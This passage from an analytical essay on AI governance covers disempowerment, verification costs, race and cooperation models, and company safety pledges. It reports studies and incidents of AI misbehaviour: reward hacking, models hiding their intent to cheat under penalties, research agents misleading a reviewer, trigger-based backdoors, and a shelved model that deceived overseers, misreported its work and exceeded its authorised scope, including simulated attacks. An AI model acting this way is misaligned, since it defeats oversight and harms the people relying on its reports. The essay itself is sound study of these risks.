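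Corrections also take time. Britain passed a law to protect factory apprentices in 1802 but had no professional factory inspectors until 1833. Sornette, Lera and Wu argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) that AGI would shorten timescales and remove the margin of error that has let inconsistent institutions survive. If so, a thirty-year delay would be a much bigger problem than it was for Britain.

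Aligned AI could speed up the correction. Kulveit and colleagues themselves want AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. A fishmonger's delegate could read all 4,000 pages of a bill on port fees and might warn her in time about a clause that would ruin her. But the port would have AI too, probably much more of it, and could use it to lobby for that clause.

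Kulveit and colleagues may also assume too much about AI progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like theirs for assuming that this progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their power. That assumption is open to doubt, because chip factories and data centres need investors, electricity and political peace, and a country in which most people had lost their income might have trouble supplying them. Such an interruption would not be a good outcome, but it might give people a chance to change course.

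### Work that nobody can afford to check

Another reply is that people will own the AI firms and can therefore direct them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live comfortably on their shares, but doubt that owning them would preserve people's power. They cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares such owners to the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. Many of those aristocrats kept their estates, so the example supports the fear of losing relative power better than the fear of destitution, although most people own far less than the aristocrats did.

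Owners also need to know what their firms are doing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of having AI do a task is falling quickly, while the cost of checking the result can't fall nearly as fast because it depends on human time and experience. The paper sorts work into four zones. The examples from the port are not from the paper.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
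|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: this week's berth schedule | Runaway risk zone: a thirty-year flood defence plan |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: repairing a damaged lock gate | Pure tacit zone: judging whether dockers will trust a new manager |

They worry most about the runaway risk zone, because a firm can gain from using unchecked work there. Suppose the port's agents redesign its fuel tanks. A thorough human check costs $3 million and would catch any serious flaw. There is a 1% chance of such a flaw, which would cause $1 billion of damage, with the port bearing $100 million and the town the rest. Skipping the check saves the port $3 million and costs it $1 million on average, so it skips the check. But the average loss to the port and the town together is $10 million, which is more than the check costs.

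Catalini and colleagues call this unpriced risk a "Trojan Horse" externality. An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it, and they want liability rules that make firms bear such costs. If the port had to pay for all the damage, spending $3 million on the check would save it $10 million on average. But if the port is worth only $200 million, it can't lose more than that, so its average loss is $2 million, which is less than the price of the check, and it still skips it. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer able to cover the whole $1 billion would have to charge far more for unchecked tanks.

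Checking may also get harder, because people learn to check work by doing that work themselves. If AI takes the junior jobs, there will be fewer experienced people in twenty years. Today's experts are also recording what they know, and firms can use those records to train the experts' replacements. AI could check other AI, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the checkers may share the blind spots of the systems they check, which would give people unjustified confidence in the results.

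Catalini and colleagues' strongest evidence is that the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, are ones where people can check the result in seconds. This fits their theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that early models were only good at short tasks. Some checks also need hardly any human time, as when a computer verifies a formal mathematical proof that took years to find. The gap between what AI can do and what people can verify therefore depends partly on how much people invest in closing it, which Catalini and colleagues recognise when they call for verification tools to be a public good.

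### A worked example of two growth rates

How long people would have to respond depends largely on the gap between two growth rates. The numbers here are illustrative and not a forecast. Suppose that autonomous firms, which AI agents run without human managers, start with 1% of an economy's output and grow by 50% a year. Human-run firms start with the other 99% and grow by 5% a year. After *t* years, the ratio of autonomous to human-run output is

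(1/99) × (1.50/1.05)^*t*.

The autonomous firms have half of all output when this ratio reaches 1, which happens when

*t* = ln(99)/ln(1.50/1.05) ≈ 12.9 years.

Suppose a government imposes a levy on autonomous firms that cuts their growth to 10% a year. The same formula, with 1.10 in place of 1.50, gives about 99 years.

| Years from the start | Autonomous share, no levy | Autonomous share, with levy |
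|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 6% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 26% | 1.6% |
| 13 | 51% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 93% | 2.5% |

After five years without the levy, autonomous firms would have only 6% of output, and a politician could plausibly say that the risk had been exaggerated. Eight years later they would have half. A smaller start wouldn't delay this by much, since firms that began with 0.1% of output would reach half in about 19 years instead of 13.

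Nobody in the example gets poorer. By the time the autonomous firms account for half of all output, the human-run firms produce nearly twice as much as they did at the start. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, this is at most relative disempowerment.

The model leaves out a great deal, including who owns the autonomous firms and what they make. A firm without human managers might still serve human customers and pay dividends to human shareholders. The model also omits trade between autonomous and human-run firms, which could help the human-run firms grow faster. It doesn't include human-run firms that become autonomous, which would speed up the shift to autonomous firms.

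The assumption of constant growth is even more doubtful. By the time autonomous firms produced half of output, the whole economy would be growing by more than 27% a year, a rate no large economy has ever come close to sustaining. Land, electricity and chips would probably run short well before then. If bottlenecks limited autonomous firms to 7% growth a year while human-run firms grew by 5%, autonomous firms would take about 240 years to reach half of output. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly therefore has good reason to worry less about this kind of selection, at least for now.

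The levy also has to apply everywhere. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size and only one imposes the levy. After 13 years, the country without it would have an economy about twice as large as the other's, and could probably afford a much larger army. Kulveit and colleagues warn about this problem when they discuss limits on AI's influence. They add that the more valuable the activity a rule prevents, the more companies gain by getting around it. They therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

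### One authority for the whole world

In his 2004 essay, Bostrom argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could stop evolution from eliminating what people value. Such a policy would change which kinds of minds thrive, for example by taxing minds that only copied themselves and using the money to support minds that also had friends. To enforce it, Bostrom proposed a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. A singleton could impose the same tax on every country and stop any of them from opting out.

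Bostrom (2006) writes in the abstract of *What is a singleton?* that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. The reason he gives for wanting a good one is that it could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable while many independent powers exist. The two-country example might be such a problem, because each government would like the levy if the other imposed it too but fears imposing it alone.

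The danger of a singleton is tyranny. Foreign armies have brought down some tyrants, and others have fallen when their own soldiers refused to obey. A singleton would have no foreign rivals, and if it had AI police, there might be nobody to refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such police could shut down unrest before it put any pressure on the government. A bad singleton could therefore last far longer than any previous tyranny, and a good one might turn bad after a few decades, when it would be too late to get rid of it.

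There are less drastic options. Hendrycks suggests government regulation, along with institutions in which cooperators band together to stop others from exploiting them. Governments could agree on the levy by treaty and give a common body only the power to inspect firms and punish evasion. That would be much less dangerous than a world government. It would also be weaker, because a large country that left the treaty could expect to outgrow the members, who would have to deter it with a penalty that outweighed the extra growth.

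## Does good AI behaviour have to be designed?

Retraining a few lawbreaking port agents in every round can hold back selection only if developers know how to make an AI system behave well. Developers have a lot of influence over how a system behaves, but much less control than programmers have over ordinary software, because they don't write out what a modern model will do. They train it, see how it behaves, and train it again.

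### How a model comes to behave as it does

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. This stage, called pretraining, teaches the model subjects such as physics and French. The model also learns how people talk about promises, cruelty and excuses, which it needs to predict novels and court judgments well. At this point it can continue almost any text, including a con man's letter, and has no settled character.

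Developers then train the model to imitate examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high reward. The reward may come from people who compare answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), from another model that scores answers against written principles, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

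Developers choose some of an AI's behaviour much more deliberately than the rest. A supplier might specify that its port agents never move explosives without a signed permit, and test whether they obey. It might also want them to handle complaints fairly, but nobody can list every fair answer. The supplier therefore cultivates fairness with examples and general principles, and hopes the agents will apply them sensibly to new complaints. The agents may also turn out to be ruder to captains who write poor English, which nobody at the supplier wanted or thought to test for. Cultivating behaviour is a bit like growing a crystal, in Hayek's example, where people set the conditions but don't place the individual atoms.

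### The case for alignment by default

Some people expect ordinary development to produce well-behaved AI without any special effort, a view known as alignment by default. One version holds that if pretraining has already given a model the human concept of honesty, later training only has to bring it out, which may not take much data. Zhou and colleagues, in *LIMA* (2023), turned a pretrained model into a decent assistant with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. But those examples mostly taught it to be helpful, and a model could understand honesty without being honest, as a good fraudster does.

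The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, instead compares alignment to aviation safety. There is no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. People discover metal fatigue in an engine, make inspections compulsory, and move on to the next problem. Decker expects developers to fix AI's faults one at a time too.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replies with a story in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker. They beat him for every mistake they notice, so he soon stops making mistakes that they notice. They would still be unwise to clone him a million times and give the clones superhuman strength. The story assumes that an AI system has wishes of its own from the start, as a captured man does, and someone who trusts pretraining would deny this. But Alexander is right that good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of good behaviour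 without it. Decker's own example also supports the planners' case fairly well, because compulsory inspections require a coordinated effort.

### Behaviour that nobody chose

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values that models had acquired by accident. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, using a list of several hundred outcomes. They then gave each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², so that the chance of preferring *x* to *y* is

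P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)/√(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y* and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. No set of utilities can predict answers well if they are random or go round in circles. The utilities fitted larger models better than smaller ones, which suggests that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. Some of the preferences were ugly. OpenAI's GPT-4o implicitly valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. OpenAI presumably never asked for this.

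But the test forced models to choose, and a person forced to make hundreds of such choices might also produce a ranking they would reject. Answers about hypothetical lives also don't show what a model would do as an agent in a port. Mazeika and colleagues shifted one model's preferences by training it towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, so accidental values need not be permanent.

Training on one narrow task can also change behaviour in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it advised a bored user to try random expired medications and chose Hitler as its favourite historical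 figure. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity class, so the code alone can't explain it. Perhaps the model learned what sort of character would secretly provide such code and became more like it.

In a later experiment, some of the same researchers trained a model to give the nineteenth-century names of birds, and it started to express nineteenth-century opinions about women. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, was among those who saw some good news in the original finding. If a little bad training can affect a model's behaviour broadly, a little good training might too, and developers wouldn't have to teach every virtue separately. This supports alignment by default, but it also means a model's character may depend on parts of its training that nobody thought of as moral education.

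In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on real Anthropic coding exercises, then trained it on those exercises. The paper's abstract, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, reports that the model's misbehaviour spread beyond the exercises. Safety training with ordinary chat questions made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

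Preventing the cheating solved the problem, and so did more varied safety training. More surprisingly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also worked. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not become worse in other ways. One such instruction, reproduced in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), asks the model to cheat whenever it can because this helps researchers find flaws in their exercises. The remedy seems fragile. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that first training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour did not give the same protection.

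### Training that rewards high scores

Reward hacking is a form of cheating in which an AI earns a reward without doing the task as its designers intended. Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026) gives an example from Google DeepMind, in which an agent had to stack one block on another. The reward depended on the height of one part of the block, so the agent turned the block over instead of stacking it.

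Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks that giving AI models high rewards for good results could end in disaster. He made the argument in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports his explanation that these rewards encourage rampant cheating and enormous efforts to cover it up. The host's summary in the published version of Christiano's lectures adds that penalties sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly rather than to stop.

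Penalising cheating can train a model to cheat in ways that are hard to catch. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 1 on 60% of tasks and nothing on the rest, so it averages 0.6. Cheating earns 1 if nobody notices and −1 if somebody does. If checkers catch 30% of cheating, it averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and training favours honest work. But if the model happens to find a method that checkers catch only 10% of the time, cheating that way averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and training favours that method. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* reports a similar result at OpenAI, where researchers could read a model's written reasoning. When they penalised the model for stating an intention to cheat, it stopped stating the intention and kept cheating.

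Christiano thinks an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes they won't, but still considers the risk exceptionally high with realistic government responses. He also says any such number is a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). There is strong evidence that rewards can teach AI to cheat, but it is much less certain that cheating would lead to takeover. The host acknowledges in the summary that the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't treat humans as obstacles or try to take over completely.

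In August 2026, Anthropic tested how far such cheating spreads by training a version of Claude, its AI model, on the worst exercises its researchers could find, and named it Hacker Opus. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hacker Opus cheated readily in tests, but was no worse than the regular model at tasks that didn't involve hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, but would do such things if the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

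This looks better than the 2025 result, because the bad behaviour stayed mostly within graded tasks. But much real work is graded too. A port manager's weekly scoring of agents on fuel costs and waiting times is much like a test, and the agents might treat it as one. Astral Codex Ten describes a more hopeful comment by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that models can hack an automatic grader but can only flatter or manipulate a human one. Their misbehaviour towards people may therefore be less dramatic, but also harder to notice.

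Developers mostly fix the flaws in their training exercises one at a time, as they find them. Beren (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, expects this to fail eventually because it sets human effort against AI that keeps getting better at finding loopholes. He considers reward hacking intrinsic to current reinforcement learning.

### AI that looks for the remedies

Developers can also use AI to defend against alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, and set five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on each. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes. It then saw the scores and tried again, repeating the process for up to 48 hours.

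Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved,

(new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score),

and combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean. A method that achieved half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 33%. This made it harder to succeed by fixing a narrow symptom. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. They did not remove the faults. In two comparison runs on flattery, for example, the complete system achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

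For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best idea was chosen from about 150 attempts. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour and a person $150.

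In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for ways to train an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is some of the best evidence that light training can bring out good behaviour, although the early version had already had some alignment training. It is weaker evidence that good behaviour doesn't have to be designed, since people chose the ten faults and decided how to measure them.

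The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these they resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. Chen and colleagues caught and excluded these attempts, but warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Some faults have no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such faults could contain errors that neither humans nor agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it, and that developers would then be confident in a dangerous model.

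### Constitutions, specifications and laws

Developers also write down the behaviour they want. Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. It mostly explains values and the reasons for them, because Anthropic expects a model with good judgement to handle new situations better than one that follows a list of rules. OpenAI's Model Spec focuses more on whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the businesses that build products on the model, then those of users.

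In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that developers build agents to refuse illegal orders. They call an agent that would break the law for its employer an "AI henchman". A human accountant may refuse to falsify a port's cargo records for fear of prison, but an obedient agent has no such fear. O'Keefe and colleagues would give agents legal duties without necessarily giving them rights, and would require law-following agents in some high-stakes uses, especially in government.

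| Design | Fixed in advance | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution for Claude | A few absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, and a priority for human oversight | Most everyday conduct |
| Model Spec | The order of authority, and some rules that no business or user can override | What an instruction means in a case it doesn't cover |
| Law-following AI | A duty to refuse illegal acts, even when ordered to commit them | What unclear laws require, and everything the law allows |

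Researchers only partly know how well models follow these documents. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, gave twelve leading models questions that set one value against another. In more than 70,000 cases the models disagreed sharply, often because the written principles conflicted or were too vague to settle the question. Later training can also create exceptions. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that rewarding constitution-trained models for harmful answers after a particular opening sentence taught them to treat that sentence as a trigger. Law-following AI is still a proposal, so it has no track record. It would also give little protection against a bad law, such as the statute that made land count as abandoned after one second.

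A model can fall well short of its developer's specification. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks agents to stay within the scope the user has agreed to. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

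GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved in one respect: it was less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, thinks this trade-off is unavoidable. An agent that can invent a way round a problem can also invent a way round a rule. But this doesn't show how bad the trade-off has to be, since many employees are both persistent and honest.

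OpenAI's tests worked here, and OpenAI cancelled a launch because of them, but it also set the standard for passing. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the earlier model carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and did it anyway. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have realised that it was in a simulation, so the figure doesn't measure how often customers would see such behaviour.

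OpenAI planned to look for the cause, keep the same base model, and reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #195*. The episode fits both Decker's picture of fixing faults as they appear and Christiano's fear that more reward training may hide a fault instead of removing it.

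### Well-behaved systems that go wrong together

Minai doesn't expect perfect alignment, and would settle for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone. We expect about the same from decent people, but AI agents may act far more often. If a country had 10 million agents that each took 1,000 actions a day, and 99.99% of those actions were acceptable, the agents would still take a million unacceptable actions every day. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake at the same time, so the failures might be clustered.

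Systems can also produce a bad result together when each does what its owner wants. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program apparently set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper, while the other's program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Either rule would have been harmless alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% each round. It passed $23 million before somebody stepped in.

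A modern AI agent would probably notice that a textbook shouldn't cost $23 million, but it might not notice a bad result that looks reasonable given what it can see. A shipping line that is often late can use another port if one port's agents turn it away. If every port's agents turn it away, the line goes out of business, even though each agent made a sensible decision and could explain it honestly.

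Obedience also doesn't solve the problem of the two developers who agreed to test their models for three months, because perfectly obedient agents would help each of them break the agreement. Law-following agents would refuse if the law required the three months of testing, but people would first have to pass that law and apply it to both developers.

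## What makes people, firms and states keep to the rules?

A law that made both developers test their models for three months would still depend on people obeying it. One developer could secretly train agents that ignore the law. A government could exempt its own military projects, and a user could steal a model and remove its safeguards. Any of them could undo much of what well-behaved AI and good rules achieve.

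### Punishment and the chance of getting caught

Suppose someone stands to gain *G* by breaking a rule, and faces a penalty *F* if the authorities catch them, which happens with probability *p*. Breaking the rule doesn't pay when

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*.

The supplier of a port's agents, for example, might make $2 million by spying on the cargo. If the fine is $10 million and inspectors catch one spy in ten, the average fine per spy is only $1 million, so spying is profitable. The government could remove the expected profit by doubling either the fine or the share of spies caught. But a judge may hesitate to ruin one firm for something that nine others got away with, and criminologists tend to find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity.

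No court can force the United States or China to pay a fine, so powerful states keep agreements mostly because of what they expect from each other later.

### Dealing with the same rival again

Suppose the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma face the same choice every three months. A developer gets 5 for breaking the testing agreement alone (*T*, for temptation), 3 if both keep it (*R*, for reward) and 1 if both break it (*P*, for punishment). Each developer keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, and then breaks it forever.

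Let *d* be the weight that a developer puts on the next round compared with this one. It covers both impatience and the chance that there won't be a next round. If a payoff three months away is worth 95% of one today, and there is an 80% chance that both firms will still be competing by then, *d* is 0.76. Keeping the agreement forever is worth *R*/(1 − *d*). Breaking it now is worth *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*), a single large payoff followed by small ones. Keeping it is at least as good when

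*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So two selfish companies can keep an agreement without a court if each cares at least half as much about next quarter as about this one. But it is also an equilibrium for both to break the agreement from the start, so each also needs some reason to expect the other to keep it at first.

This assumes that each developer notices cheating straight away. If cheating goes unseen for *k* rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each of them before the other retaliates, and the condition becomes

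*d*^*k* ≥ 0.5.

| Rounds of unseen cheating | Time, at three months a round | Smallest *d* that sustains the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 0.50 |
| 2 | 6 months | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 year | 0.84 |
| 8 | 2 years | 0.92 |

A developer with a *d* of 0.8 would keep the agreement if its rival could discover a breach within nine months, but would cheat if discovery took a year. Faster verification can therefore make up for a lack of patience. Negotiators can also arrange faster verification, whereas they can't do much to make a company or a government care more about the future.

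The record of arms control fits this fairly well. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while running an enormous secret weapons programme. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's bases, and both countries destroyed the missiles it covered. Missiles are easier to count than germs, though, so inspections may not be the only reason the 1987 treaty worked. AI resembles both cases, because a large data centre uses too much electricity to hide easily, but nobody can tell from outside whether a model has had its three months of testing. An AI agreement between the United States and China, which some long-run plans depend on, would probably need inspectors who could check the testing as well as the buildings.

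Verification can also produce false alarms. If each developer punishes any breach forever, a single mistaken accusation ends the agreement. Milder punishments and a way to settle disputes would help the agreement survive such mistakes, but they would also deter cheating less.

AGI itself may be the hardest case, because it could end the game. Suppose there is a 40% chance each quarter that somebody builds AGI and wins the contest for good. Then *d* can't be higher than 0.6, and cheating pays if it goes unseen for just two rounds. Developers who would have kept their word for years might break it as AGI gets close, when it matters most. (Promises to AI systems have a different weakness, since a system that can't retaliate gives people little selfish reason to keep them.)

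### Rules that people accept

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler concluded that people obey mainly because they think the authorities are legitimate, and that fear of punishment matters less. He drew on telephone interviews with 1,575 people in Chicago about what they thought of the police and courts and how well they themselves obeyed the law. About half answered again a year later. People may not be candid about their own crimes, and the conclusion may not hold for companies or governments, which are not much like individuals.

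But a company can break a rule only if enough of its staff go along with it. An engineer at the port supplier might refuse to help spy on the cargo, or might tell a newspaper about the spying, and she is more likely to do either if she thinks the rule against it is fair. Planners who lack the right to bind people do wrong by imposing rules on them, and may also find those rules harder to enforce. This protection would weaken if obedient AI agents replaced staff like the engineer.

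Tyler's finding does not explain where respect for the law comes from. The legal scholar Hadfield and the political scientist Weingast argue that most accounts of law assume either that a government can already punish people or that people already like to follow rules. Neither assumption helps someone trying to build a legal order where none exists.

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) model law without a government or goodwill. A seller deals separately with two buyers, neither of whom cares what happens to the other. The seller can profit by cheating either buyer, and only a boycott by both will stop him. The buyers also disagree about what counts as cheating, because each judges by their own circumstances. A third party with no power to punish anyone then publishes rulings on what is wrongful. Each buyer now has a selfish reason to join a boycott over a wrong done to the other,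 because if one stayed out, everyone would conclude that boycotts no longer worked, and that buyer would lose protection too.

Ports could likewise boycott a supplier that spied on them. But one port might regard a record of cargo weights as spying while another regards it as routine maintenance, and they could hardly organise a boycott until a body they both trusted had ruled on the question. Hadfield and Weingast find that such a body's rules have to be general, stable, impersonal and open to new kinds of complaint, qualities people usually associate with the rule of law. They mention medieval Iceland and gold-rush California as places that apparently had legal order without a central enforcer.

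The proof shows that such an order can last once it exists, but not how it would start. A boycott is also not a credible threat if every port depends on the same supplier. Still, planners following this model would have a more modest task than building a world police force. They could issue rulings and leave much of the punishment to customers, insurers and other governments.

### A race with one winner

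Cooperation is especially difficult if the first developer to build AGI wins everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

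A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All of them choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the cut gains it *εse*/*μ*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

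*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if that number is above 1. Safety falls when there are more teams or more enmity. It also falls when *μ* is small, because the teams are then so close in ability that skimping on precautions can easily decide the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows every team's capability. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when *μ* is 2, which means that differences in capability can be twice as large as the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

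| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five makes things much worse in every row. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is larger still, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

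More surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when nobody knows who is ahead. A leader who sees a rival just behind has a strong reason to drop precautions that it could keep with a comfortable lead. This does not necessarily count against verification, because inspectors need to know who is cheating, not who is ahead. Ideally, an inspector would confirm that a developer had tested its AI system without revealing how capable the system was. That would be difficult, because tests for dangerous abilities also show how capable a system is.

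Reducing enmity between teams may be the most practical of the model's remedies. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this by sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Merging also reduces the number of teams, but it leaves fewer independent developers to check each other.

The model leaves out much that matters in practice. Teams choose their safety level once and can't punish each other later. Precautions always slow them down, which is doubtful if customers avoid unreliable products. Exactly one team wins, whereas developers have so far kept releasing competing AI models within months of each other. On the other hand, every team in the model understands the risk perfectly and loses everything in a disaster. A real developer that thought the danger was imaginary would probably take even fewer precautions. The direction of each effect is worth taking seriously,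 but the percentages aren't forecasts.

### What companies promised in 2026

AI companies made, revised and abandoned enough commitments in 2026 to give these models a rough test.

| Commitment | Planned, or a reaction to an incident? | Who outside the company can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, dropped in February | Planned | Nobody |
| OpenAI's training pause in September | Reaction | Nobody |
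| Calls in September to "pace the frontier" | Planned, but without agreed terms | Nobody |
| White House accord of 29 September | Planned, after a run of incidents | Nobody, unless it becomes law |
| State laws on safety frameworks and audits | Planned | State governments |

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026. It blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

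Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) calls this a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is close to the reasoning in the race model. But the policy also says that this situation had not yet arisen, so Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected a conflict with its rivals, not because it was already in one.

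The old pledge did have some effect. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) says that the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is the company's own assessment, though the rival frameworks are public. Anthropic also says that these safeguards came at a reasonable cost, but that one company might be unable to provide later ones alone. So the promise lasted while it was fairly easy to keep, which is roughly what the deterrence condition predicts when nobody can impose a penalty.

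It was also hard to tell when the pledge applied. Anthropic's models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available before they finished. Outsiders have little chance of catching a company that breaks its pledge if the company itself can't tell whether it has done so.

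People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The employee accepts that Anthropic was responsible for making the policy seem more binding than it was. A commenter on the post replies that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

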